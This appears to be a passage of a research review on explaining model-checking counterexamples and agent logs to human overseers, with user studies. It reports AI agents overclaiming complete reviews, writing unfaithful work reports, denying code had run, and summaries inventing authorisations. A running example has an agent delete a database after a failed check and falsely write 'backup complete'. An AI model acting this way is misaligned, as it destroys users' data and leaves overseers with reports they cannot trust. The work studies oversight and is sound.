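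*Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language* (Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work that treats finding the smallest set as a shortest-path problem. If each transition has length −ln p, where p is its probability, the lengths along a path add up to −ln of the path's probability, so the most probable path is the shortest. The timeout path has length −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53, and the mismatch path −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.61. An algorithm can list the unsafe paths from shortest to longest and stop when their total probability exceeds the limit.

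The list can still be far too long to read. Suppose the check runs in the background and the agent looks at it once a minute. Each minute, the check passes with probability 0.009, the agent gives up and deletes the database with probability 0.001, and otherwise it waits. The total probability of unsafe deletion is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. But the most probable unsafe path has probability only 0.001, so the smallest counterexample to a limit of 0.05 has 69 paths, which differ only in how many minutes the agent waited. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) notes that these sets are very large and that many of their paths are very improbable and can be nearly identical. It therefore collects similar paths into groups called witnesses and gives each group's total probability.

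A critical subsystem is a part of the model in which the probability of reaching a bad state already exceeds the limit, so there is no need to list paths. For the waiting agent, two states are enough: a waiting state that loops back to itself and a state in which the agent has deleted the database. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier method that finds a critical subsystem with the fewest states.

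Small path sets and small subsystems both leave out any risk that is not needed to exceed the limit. With a limit of 0.05, neither would include the mismatch. The owner might fix the agent's response to timeouts, which would lower the risk to 0.01 and satisfy the property, without learning about the remaining risk. The mismatch is arguably the worse flaw, because the agent deletes the original after learning that the copy is faulty, but the selection is based on probability and ignores severity. The timeout path alone also doesn't show whether the total risk is 0.08 or 0.5, so the total should appear next to it.

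### Describing a subsystem in sentences

A critical subsystem with dozens of states is still hard to read. Feng and colleagues turn it into sentences, using the example of a warehouse robot that carries parts from a pick-up area to a delivery area and should keep out of a zone where people work. They model the warehouse as a grid. In each cell the robot chooses an action, such as "move east", but it sometimes ends up in a different neighbouring cell because its sensors are imperfect. Every sentence has the form "the robot takes [action] when [condition] holds".

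The tool searches for the counterexample and its sentences at the same time. It minimises the number of sentences under these constraints:

- The probability of reaching the forbidden zone from the start exceeds the limit.
- In each state, this probability is at most the average over the next states, weighted by how likely the chosen action is to lead to each.
- The robot has a chosen action in every state of the counterexample.
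- At least one of the sentences describes each chosen action.

One sentence can describe many states. On a map with nine cells, the counterexample has six states but needs only four sentences, because the robot moves south in three cells north of the pick-up area, and one sentence covers all three. The reduction is much greater on larger maps, with a limit of 0.1 on the probability of entering the zone.

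| Map | States in the model | States in the counterexample | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 39 | 3 |
| 30 × 30 | 900 | 29 | 3 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 79 | 3 |
| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 99 | 3 |

Each result took less than a minute. The method that minimises states found a counterexample of 19 states on the second map, about half the size, but exceeded its one-hour limit on the three largest maps. The tool by Feng and colleagues accepts more states if describing them takes no more sentences, which seems right when a person will read only the sentences.

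The sentences contain less information than the subsystem, though. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences describe more behaviour than the counterexample contains, because the robot may move south in some cells north of the pick-up area and do something else in others. For the server agent, the sentence "The agent deletes the old database when the check has not passed" would cover both unsafe paths but omit that the agent deletes it only half the time after a mismatch.

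The four sentences also leave out the probabilities, which fully explain why the robot enters the human zone on the nine-cell map. According to the sentences, the robot moves south when it is north of the pick-up area, east when it is west of the area and north when it is inside, and it stops in the human zone. A robot that carried out these moves exactly would go back and forth between the pick-up area and the cell above it, and never enter the human zone. The actual robot enters because its moves sometimes go astray. An overseer might look for a bad instruction in the plan when the problem is that the route passes too close to people for a robot with unreliable sensors. Feng and colleagues measured how short the explanations were, but not whether anyone understood them.

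The sentences come from a fixed template, so they at least cannot include invented events, as an explanation written by a language model might.

### Grouping failures by kind

Vick, Kang and Tripakis (2021), in *Counterexample Classification*, sort all the counterexamples to a property into a few classes. The user supplies predicates, which are the terms in which the tool may describe a run. Some are general, such as "equals" and "earlier than", and others belong to the subject, such as "the attacker sends a message that someone else sent before". The tool then works as follows:

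1. Ask the model checker for a counterexample.
2. List every fact about it that the predicates can express, and join these facts into one description.
3. Check that every run of the model that fits the description violates the property. If some run does not, report that the predicates are too weak and stop.
4. Remove facts that are not needed to guarantee the violation. The shorter description usually fits more runs.
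5. Exclude all runs that fit the description and ask for another counterexample. Repeat until there are none.
6. Remove any class whose runs all belong to other classes.

The user receives each description with an example run. Vick and colleagues tested the tool on two versions of the Needham-Schroeder protocol, a method with known weaknesses for setting up private communication. In their model, Alice and Bob must keep a key secret from an attacker, Eve. The team counted 270,000 counterexamples before the computer ran out of memory. Using only general predicates, the tool reduced them to two classes.

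That is an impressive reduction, but the class descriptions contain very little information. In one, Alice sends a message and Eve later knows the key. Eve knowing the key is the violation itself, so the description adds only that Alice sent something first. The tool described an actual attack only after Vick and colleagues, who already knew about the attack, added a predicate for it, which produced a third class. Someone who did not know what to look for would get only the two vague classes, and an unfamiliar kind of failure would be grouped into one of them without being identified.

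The server agent has the same problem. If the predicates can mention deletion and *verified*, the tool may return a single class, "the agent deletes the database while the check has not passed", which only restates the broken rule. If the predicates instead describe the result of the check, the tool would return two classes, deletion after a timeout and deletion after a mismatch. These are useful to an overseer because they show both failures, whereas the smallest path set left out the mismatch. The classes do not show how likely each failure is, but a tool could restore this information by adding up the probabilities in each class, which gives 0.08 for the timeout and 0.01 for the mismatch.

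The claim to cover every counterexample also holds only for runs up to a maximum length. For one version of the protocol, with the extra predicate, the tool took 10 seconds when the maximum was 10 steps and over half an hour when it was 100.

### Failures that appear only when runs are compared

Suppose the server agent announces its maintenance times on a public page and postpones maintenance when the database contains an unfinished payroll. In one run it announces "tonight", and in another "tomorrow". Neither announcement reveals anything by itself, but someone who compares the two runs can see that the public page depends on confidential data.

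A requirement that relates several runs to each other is called a hyperproperty. An extension of linear temporal logic called HyperLTL can express this one:

∀π ∀π′. G(in_π ↔ in_π′) → G(out_π ↔ out_π′)

Here π and π′ stand for any two runs, *in* for the public input and *out* for the public output. Two runs that always have the same public input must always have the same public output, so a counterexample is a pair of runs that violates this rule.

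Pairs of runs are hard to read as raw output. *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results* (Horak, Coenen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 140-line counterexample for a small system that shares a resource between two processes. The paper's tool, HyperVis, shows a counterexample in five linked views: the formula, a diagram of the system's states, a table of both runs, a compact timeline and a short text. Pointing at an item in one view highlights the matching items in the others. The tool also identifies which parts of the formula contributed to the violation, and can grey out or remove everything else.

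The filter can remove most of a table. Horak and colleagues checked a widely used design for communication between chips against the requirement that nobody should be able to tell from the bus output which device the controller was addressing. The table of the two runs had 680 columns. With the filter on and with inputs and internal memory hidden, only one output remained, and it differed between the runs at step 6.

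Six people with model-checking experience tried HyperVis, and all of them found the faults in three examples, one of which had 29 steps and 50 variables. They had just seen a demonstration, and nobody did the same tasks without the tool, so the sessions do not show how much it helped.

*Explaining hyperproperty violations* points out a more basic limitation, which is that HyperVis highlights only variables that appear in the formula. The formula above refers to public inputs and outputs, so HyperVis would highlight "tonight" and "tomorrow" but not the payroll. Turning on the filter would hide the payroll altogether, so the overseer would learn that there is a leak but not what information is leaked.

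*Explaining hyperproperty violations* therefore looks for actual causes among the system's inputs, whether or not the formula mentions them. A solver first finds the inputs that forced each transition in the two runs. These inputs and those that bear directly on the formula form a small set of candidates that contains every cause. The algorithm then changes the candidates, first one at a time and then in larger combinations, and tests whether the violation disappears, holding some outputs at their recorded values if necessary. In the paper's main example, the algorithm identified the secret input that HyperVis had missed.

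On six examples, finding all the causes took between 0.06 and 1.5 seconds. Each example had between 2 and 24 causes, and an overseer who receives 24 alternative causes needs a further summary. The method also handles only properties about all combinations of runs. No finite set of runs can refute a property that requires some matching run to exist, because refuting it means showing that the whole system contains no such run.

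### What carries over to sampled runs of an AI agent

All of these methods start from a model that contains every branch and, where needed, its probability. But when an agent chooses its actions with a language model, testers usually have only a sample of runs.

Suppose a tester runs the server agent 100 times and sees nine unsafe deletions. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 4% to 16%, so the tester cannot tell whether the agent exceeds a limit of 5%. Distinguishing a rate of 9% from a limit of 8.5% would take about 12,600 runs. There is also a 37% chance that 100 runs include no deletion after a mismatch, in which case no diagram, class or sentence based on those runs could show that failure.

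Forcing the rare results, as in the ddmin tests, helps a great deal if the tester knows how often they occur. Suppose the tester makes the check time out in 50 runs and report a mismatch in another 50, and sees unsafe deletions in all 50 of the first group and 25 of the second. Weighting these rates by how often each result normally occurs gives 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.09, as before. But now, even if both deletion rates were at the low end of their 95% intervals, the total would be about 0.08, well above the 5% limit. The same number of runs is therefore enough to show that the agent exceeds the limit, and both kinds of failure appear many times. The method still cannot reveal a branch that nobody thought to force, such as a check that passes because it examined the wrong file.

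Smallest path sets work poorly for language model agents, because a language model words its messages and orders its steps a little differently each time. Almost every sampled run is unique, so a tool has to group runs before it can count them. The classes from Vick and colleagues are a natural way to group them, since a program can test whether a logged run fits a class's description. But without a formal model, nobody can prove that every run that fits a class is unsafe, or that the classes cover all unsafe runs.

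Claims about what is possible change more. One sampled continuation is enough to show that the agent can still reach a passed check, but sampling can never close a state in Rensink's sense, because the agent might do something new in the next sample. Knowing whether recovery is possible is also less useful when the agent is a language model, which may give a sensible action a tiny probability in almost any situation. An overseer would learn more from how often the agent recovers after a timeout, which a tester can estimate by restarting the agent from that point many times.

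Comparing two runs is no longer enough to show a leak either, because the agent might announce maintenance for "tonight" in one run and "tomorrow" in the next with the same data. The tester has to run it many times both with and without the payroll and compare how often it postpones maintenance. If it does so in 60 of 100 runs with the payroll and 20 of 100 without, the page leaks information. The evidence to show the overseer is then the difference between the two rates, since no single pair of runs proves the leak.

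## Can a written explanation of the evidence be trusted?

After a tool has shortened a run, marked its causes or grouped it with similar runs, it still has to present the result to someone who may never have read a formula. A program can put the result into sentences by filling in templates that a person wrote in advance, or a language model can read the trace and write its own account.

Suppose a language model summarises the server agent's run like this: "The agent backed up the database, confirmed that the backup was complete, deleted the old copy and freed the disk space." The check timed out, and the only basis for "confirmed" is the text that the agent itself wrote to the status file in step 6. Because the summary repeats the agent's claim, it hides the violation, and an overseer who read it would have no reason to object.

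### Filling in templates

*A Language for Explaining Counterexamples* (Moreira and Campos, 2024) describes a template system for the model checker NuSMV. Its library pairs property patterns with fill-in-the-blank sentences. The tool finds the first pattern that fits the property, fills the blanks with values from the counterexample, and replaces formal expressions with everyday phrases from a dictionary.

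One example is a washing machine that should always either have error code 0 or be in its error state. In the counterexample, the machine is overloaded and enters the error state with code 4. Once the load is lighter, the machine checks its door without resetting the code. The tool's explanation gives the rule in words and adds that in the last state the error code is 4 and the machine's state is "beginDoorCheck".

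A similar template for the server agent might produce: "Whenever the agent deletes the old database, the copy must have passed its check. In state 7 the agent deletes the old database, but the copy has not passed its check." Like the structured sentences about the warehouse robot, this text cannot include an invented event. But it contains only the two values marked with red dots, so it leaves out the timeout and the status file. Another tool would have to find those causes and pass them to the template.

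An explanation built from templates contains only what the templates are given, but that includes phrases people wrote, which can be wrong. The sample dictionary by Moreira and Campos describes failures of the washing machine's rule as cases where the error code is not 0 and the machine is in the error state. In the counterexample the machine has already left the error state, so this description would be false. The tool avoided it only because a template with different wording came first in the library. The server agent's explanation would be false in the same way if someone translated the status file's value as "the backup is complete".

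Such errors are at least easy to correct, since reviewing and correcting the dictionary once fixes every later explanation. When no template fits, the tool prints "No matching pattern found" instead of an invented explanation. Moreira and Campos left user studies for future work, so their work does not show whether readers understand the sentences.

### Errors in accounts by language models

A language model can connect the timeout, the status file and the deletion in one paragraph without a template. To do this correctly, it has to know what could have happened at each point. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested this kind of knowledge in seven small environments, such as a slippery grid and a river-crossing puzzle. They used a model checker to compute exact answers to questions such as which action is best in a state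 or whether the goal can still be reached, then gave the hardest cases to three open-weight language models. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests, a mid-sized model passed 70%, and a very small one did worse than random guessing.

These tests cover the facts behind an explanation, not the explanation itself. Explaining a counterexample is also easier in one respect, because the model is given the failing path. But the model cannot explain why the timeout matters if it does not identify that the plan has no way to reach a passed check after the timeout.

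*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the reports that agents wrote about their own work with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Short reports have to leave things out, but the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more the sequence of actions in its report resembled the plan instead of the log. A report on the server agent could therefore describe a check as completed when the agent had only planned it.

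Agents also fail to disclose gaps in their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, all small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. Newer versions have since replaced some of these models.

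Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from ordinary use. They also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user's challenge, and found that 69.3% overstated what the agent's work had achieved, often after real edits and passing tests. The server agent's "backup complete" is this kind of overstatement, since the agent did make a copy and run a check.

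Other errors arise when an agent summarises a long run so that it can continue with a shorter history. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a summary that listed a payment of $531.00, which did not match the transactions on record. The agent then used the wrong figure in its final sum. An invented permission would be more dangerous, because one false "deletion approved" would be enough for the server agent to go ahead. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports that between 0.1% and 1.3% of such summaries contained an authorisation that nothing in the record supported, and 1.2% to 2.4% contained an unsupported restriction. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers examined only summaries that a simple rule had flagged.

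### Four kinds of statement

An explanation is easier to check if it separates what the log shows, what the agent said, what the property requires and what the explainer infers. The table does this for the server agent.

| Statement | Kind | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The check in step 5 returned a timeout. | Observed | The output of the check |
| The agent wrote "backup complete" to the status file in step 6. | Observed | The recorded write |
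| The backup is complete. | Said by the agent | The agent's own words |
| The agent must not delete the old database before the copy has passed its check. | Required | The owner's rule |
| The deletion went ahead because the agent writes "backup complete" whatever the result of the check. | Inferred | The plan, or reruns with a different result |

The agent wrote "backup complete", but nothing supports the claim that the backup is complete. A summary can turn the true statement into the unsupported one by dropping "the agent wrote". A template preserves this distinction if its author built it in. A language model has to recognise the distinction each time it writes, and there is good evidence that current models often fail to do so.

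### How well readers know what their evidence is

A harness is the software that calls tools for a language model and logs the run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what readers who were not present at a run can learn from its log. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. The readers were three language models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and 33 volunteers who did parts of the same work on samples.

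For each of the 140 runs, the models received the harness's log and two items from outside it: the output of the failing test before the run, and the code changes at the end. They had to list the agent's steps, name the fault it was working on, and quote the passages that supported their answers. A program then labelled each quotation with its author. The table gives the results as percentages.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
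|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model named the fault | 91 | 74 | 81 |
| Quotations from outside the harness | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Quotations of tool output in the harness's log | 47 | 25 | 32 |
| Quotations of the agent's own words | 27 | 52 | 37 |
| Quotations that were not in the material | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| Quotations with support beyond the agent's words, by the program's count | 69 | 41 | 48 |
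| The same share, by the model's own count | 87 | 96 | 94 |

The models usually found the fault, but 69% to 77% of their quotations came from the harness's log, partly because the design provided only two items from outside the log. The design does not explain why the models overrated the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's words, by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. The program's labels are imperfect, but five volunteers agreed with 82 of 100 of them, and most disagreements concerned passages that the volunteers could not find.

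The program's count may even be too high for cases like the server agent. If the agent displayed the status file after step 6, the words "backup complete" would appear in the tool output, and the program would count them as support beyond the agent's words.

Dai and colleagues also made one harness add a false sentence to its log in 14 runs. The sentence reported a successful test that the agent had never mentioned. When they asked Claude Sonnet 5 directly whether each log was a faithful account, it flagged all 14 altered logs and identified the false sentence in each, but it also rejected 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek flagged 11 of the 14 altered logs and rejected 11 of 14 honest ones, so its answers didn't distinguish between them. When they asked only what had happened, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the false sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 runs.

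The result suggests that people who want a summary should ask what happened, as they normally do, and also ask directly whether anything besides the agent's words supports each important claim. But the result comes from one model and one harness. A direct question also did not help with omissions. In another 14 runs, the harness left one of the agent's replies out of the log. One model called 7 of those logs unfaithful and the other called 8, neither reliably more often than for honest logs.

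Human readers were no better at noticing changes. The researchers carefully altered one entry in each of 115 logs. By majority vote, the volunteers identified 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% and wrongly flagged 5%.

### A record that the agent cannot alter

Readers who cannot tell from a log whether it is complete and true need something to compare it with. A digital seal does not provide this, because it proves only that nobody changed the log after it was sealed. One harness in the study sealed its log with a chain of checksums, and the seal remained valid in all 28 runs in which the researchers had made the harness write a false log.

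Dai and colleagues instead had a separate process keep a second log, called a ledger, outside the harness's control. The ledger records every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. A program then compares the two logs. An entry that appears only in the ledger is an omission, and an entry that appears only in the harness's log is an invention or a change. On 84 runs with another company's model, with all rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and produced no false alarms. It also exposed a real defect in SWE-agent, a widely used harness, which had left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs.

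An agent's report can also conflict with independent logs. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, a 2026 study of agents that unknowingly run hidden code, agents mentioned the security problem in 13 final reports. In three of those reports, the agent denied that the code had run, but the logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs.

However, a ledger would not expose the server agent's false claim. The agent really did write "backup complete", so the two logs would agree, but this would prove only that it wrote the words. To find out whether they are true, the overseer needs the result of the check from a source the agent does not control. In one of the experiments, a harness changed a failed test result to a passing one before either the model or the log received it, so the ledger's copy of the messages also contained the false result. The ledger still revealed the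 change in all 11 affected runs because it had separately recorded the code that the test program uses to signal failure.

Giving the ledger to whoever writes the explanation is not enough, so a program should do the comparison. When the three models received the ledger along with the log, they named the fault about as often as before, and the share of their quotations supported by more than the agent's words hardly changed.

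### Checking each sentence

If the record is reliable and each sentence of an explanation links to the step that supports it, a reader can check the explanation sentence by sentence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that claims about actions and outcomes need different links. "The agent copied the database" can link to the copy command, but "the backup is complete" should link to an action that verified it. In one of their sessions, an agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. A program could have marked that sentence because there was no test run to link it to.

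A person or a program then has to compare the claim with the linked step. A program can do this when the claim is precise. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read only if a line found only in that file had appeared in a tool result. For the server agent, a program could search for a "pass" result from the backup check and would find none.

Other claims require judgement, and a language model can be much too lenient when judging them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the log supported each of 99 claims. It accepted 67% of them, but a human coder accepted only 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

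Yang and colleagues got better results from a more structured check. Their tool, FaithDetector, has GPT-6 Astra extract each claim, compare it with the log, and return a verdict with the evidence and reasons. It also looks for the kinds of error the researchers had found in the retracted claims. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The comparison does not show which part of the method helped most. FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, so an overseer would also want a program's check for an irreversible action.

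The explanation should also state what it leaves out. Once every sentence has a link, a program can list the steps that no sentence refers to. An explanation of the server agent's run might end: "Not described: steps 1, 2, 4 and 8, which listed files, read disk usage, compressed logs and emptied the cache." For longer runs, the program could group routine steps by type but always show irreversible ones. This would add little to read, since commands matching a pattern for irreversible actions made up 0.3% of all actions in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, or about one for every five sessions.

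### What a link does and does not guarantee

If a program confirms that the linked passage is in the record, the reader knows that the explainer did not invent it. This check is useful because up to 15% of the quotations in the study by Dai and colleagues were not in the material. But a real passage can still be the wrong evidence. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that submitted a fix and reported the live system as "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it came from an older version, and the new one had not started. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to a summary line and reported "All clean". A later check found an error and showed that the same summary line can appear alongside errors.

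Links to the server agent's log could mislead in the same way. An explanation could say "The agent checked the copy" and correctly link to step 5, but a reader who did not open the link might assume the check had passed. It could also say "The backup is complete" and link to step 6, where the reader would find exactly those words.

*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a system that tests agents and produces reports linked to evidence. It sends an agent a series of adversarial messages, 25 in the experiments, and records the replies and any available data on tool calls. Three copies of a language model then act as jurors, with instructions to be strict, lenient or contrarian. They score the whole conversation on measures such as safety, mark each turn as a pass or some degree of failure, and quote evidence. If their scores differ too much, they can reconsider. The final report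 links the scores to particular turns.

In one example, a medical triage agent claimed to have escalated a case and added a clinical note, but the record of tool calls contained neither action. The report puts the claim next to the missing calls, so a reader can confirm the failure without trusting the jurors.

The links are less helpful when the jurors overlook something. Bousetouane, who works for the company behind the system, tested customer support agents that ran on GPT-5.5. Their median score was 6.6 out of 10 when a large model tested and judged them, and 9.0 when a small one did. Bousetouane suggests that the small model missed subtle failures. Both versions give evidence for every turn, but a reader could follow every link in the more favourable report without learning of a failure that no juror noticed. The experiments compare scores but do not test whether the quoted evidence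 justifies them, or whether the reports help anyone make a better decision.

Inferences need a different kind of link, because no single step can support them. The log of one run cannot show that the server agent would write "backup complete" regardless of the check's result. A sentence making that claim should link to the plan, or to two runs, one where the check passes and one where it times out, in which the agent writes the same words.

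## Do people judge better with explained or condensed evidence?

Researchers can test an explanation by asking people whether it helped, or by giving them problems with known answers and counting how many they solve. The two methods can give very different results. Someone who reads a clear account of the server agent's run may feel that they understand it and still approve the deletion.

So far, explanations seem to have helped people more with finding a fault they know exists than with deciding whether there is one. Engineers debugging a system usually know it has a fault, but overseers have to decide whether there is one at all.

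### Explained counterexamples at Bosch

*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann et al., 2023) reports a survey of 41 automotive engineers at Bosch and an experiment with 13 of them. The survey measured only opinion. Most respondents found formal notation hard to read. Most also had trouble identifying inconsistent requirements, although a majority already used tools such as model checkers. Of the 41, 23 thought that more readable notation would definitely increase the use of formal methods. One sceptic replied that writing the formal model is the hard part, and that anyone who can manage that can also manage the notation.

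The experiment also measured how correctly the engineers found mismatches between the requirements for a whole system and those for its parts. For example, the server's owner might require that the agent never delete an unchecked original, while the backup component is required only to make a copy and the deletion component only to wait for that copy. Both components can meet their requirements while the agent breaks the owner's rule.

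Each engineer first analysed a model checker's raw output for an airbag system. They then watched a video about the explanation method and, within fifteen days of the first test, analysed an explained counterexample for an electronic power steering system. The explanation listed the mismatched requirements and the components they belonged to. It also highlighted the faulty state and variable in the counterexample and gave the value the variable should have had.

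| Correct answers, out of 13 engineers | Raw output (airbag) | Explanation (power steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Both mismatched components | 8 | 10 |
| All mismatched requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Reason for the mismatch | 4 | 11 |
| A way to fix it | 4 | 9 |
| What the system should have done instead | 4 | 7 |

These improvements are large, even though two features of the experiment favoured the raw output. The engineers rated the power steering system, which they analysed with the explanation, as harder than the airbag system, and the researchers had already highlighted the relevant requirement in the raw output. However, all the engineers saw the explanation second, after practising on the airbag system, and no control group analysed raw output twice. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice or from differences between the two systems.

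The explanation also stated the answers to the first two questions in the table. The number of correct fixes is more informative, since the engineers had to work those out themselves. All 13 engineers, including the four who did not propose a correct fix, agreed that the explanation made them more confident they understood the problem.

The engineers knew that a requirement had failed, and every explanation they saw described a real mismatch. The experiment therefore can't show whether an explanation helps people recognise a spurious counterexample, which an overseer would also have to do.

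### Judging whether a rule is strong enough

Before trusting a checker's verdict, an overseer may want to know whether the property it checked rules out the danger they care about. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can judge this. The title stands for signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that can also require something to hold during a particular time interval.

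The 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding stationary red players. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan could meet it and still lose, or no plan could meet it.

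Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for every correct answer. Some specifications appeared as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. On average, they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants preferred the English text, but the format had no statistically significant effect on their accuracy. Translating formulas into sentences may therefore not make overseers more accurate. However, the task was harder than understanding one explained violation, because participants had to consider every plan that a specification allowed.

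Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed a loss, where errors are more dangerous. They were barely more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those familiar with formal methods tended to score better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Similarly, an overseer could approve the server agent's plan after imagining one run in which the check passes and the database is safe. A counterexample would show the overseer an unsafe run they had not imagined. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs next to specifications, but they did not test this.

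They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic judged whether a single trace satisfied a formula. This task is closer to reading a counterexample, and people were right more often. But in one round, when the trace violated the formula, they were not right significantly more often than they were wrong.

A follow-up study, also called *STL* for short (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether better teaching would help. It compared people who practised with active learning, people who also received feedback, and people who had neither. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between the groups. A short training session may therefore not be enough for overseers to judge formal rules reliably.

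### A model checker as a safety net

People may not need to read formulas if a tool applies the rules for them. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning assistant that does this with GPT-4. The user describes a task in ordinary language. The system translates the requirements into temporal logic, restates them in ordinary language and lets the user correct them. A model checker then tests the language model's plan and reports any broken rules. The language model can revise the plan, with up to three attempts in total. Users can also set a slider for each rule to control how strictly it applies.

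Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions, one of which was the language model alone. In one task, they planned how a counsellor could escort members of a quarrelling family through a hospital without leaving certain relatives alone together. Participants rated the full system higher than the language model alone for output quality, usefulness and satisfaction, but ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. These ratings are opinions, and Lee and colleagues did not measure how often participants accepted a plan that broke their rules, so the results do not show that anyone judged plans better.

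Participants described the model checker as a "safety net" that let them experiment. But lowering a rule's slider makes the system less likely to include that rule in a check. One participant set the hospital's rule that nobody may move without an escort to 70%, as a way of negotiating. Four participants said they did not understand how the percentages affected the output. If the server's owner lowered the slider for the deletion rule, a plan that deletes too early could sometimes receive a clean report.

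More encouragingly, five participants who used a version without the correction step gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their requirements. So people can sometimes notice a mistranslated rule when the rule is their own and they see it in ordinary words. Lee and colleagues did not count the mistranslations that nobody noticed.

### Reviewing a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of the kind of evidence that users of AI agents already see. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent uses a web browser to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

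In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks to run at the same time and could step in whenever they wanted. Even so, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In six of the price comparisons, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer.

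One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. Another noticed that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several focused on the final result.

The second study tested three shorter formats. Eight of the twelve participants had also taken part in the first study. They now reviewed finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct, using one of these formats:

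- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A text with citations justified the answer and linked its claims to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made.

The full trace was always available next to the condensed version. Participants could also answer that there was not enough information, and the researchers counted that answer as correct for some tasks.

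| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgements when the agent was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time when the agent was wrong | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The study measured whether people judged correctly as well as their opinions, but its comparison of formats is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each format also had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to find.

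The list of requirements may also have worked partly because it made people check more. They spent more time with it than with the other formats and went back to the original trace more often. Some participants found it confusing to see requirements without the process that led to the answer.

Participants ranked the full Magentic-UI trace last for overall preference. But those who also ranked the formats by how well they thought each would help them find errors put it first, because of its detail.

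### A new interface and the same number of missed errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements with the full trace. A green tick meant a requirement was met, a yellow question mark meant its status was unknown, and a red cross meant something contradicted it. Each requirement and assumption linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

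Participants made 37 of 48 judgements correctly (77%) with the new interface and 35 of 48 (73%) with the ordinary one. The 95% confidence interval for the effect ranged from a moderate reduction in accuracy to a large improvement, so the study does not show that the new interface helped. Readers can also work out which judgements changed from the reported averages.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
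|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |

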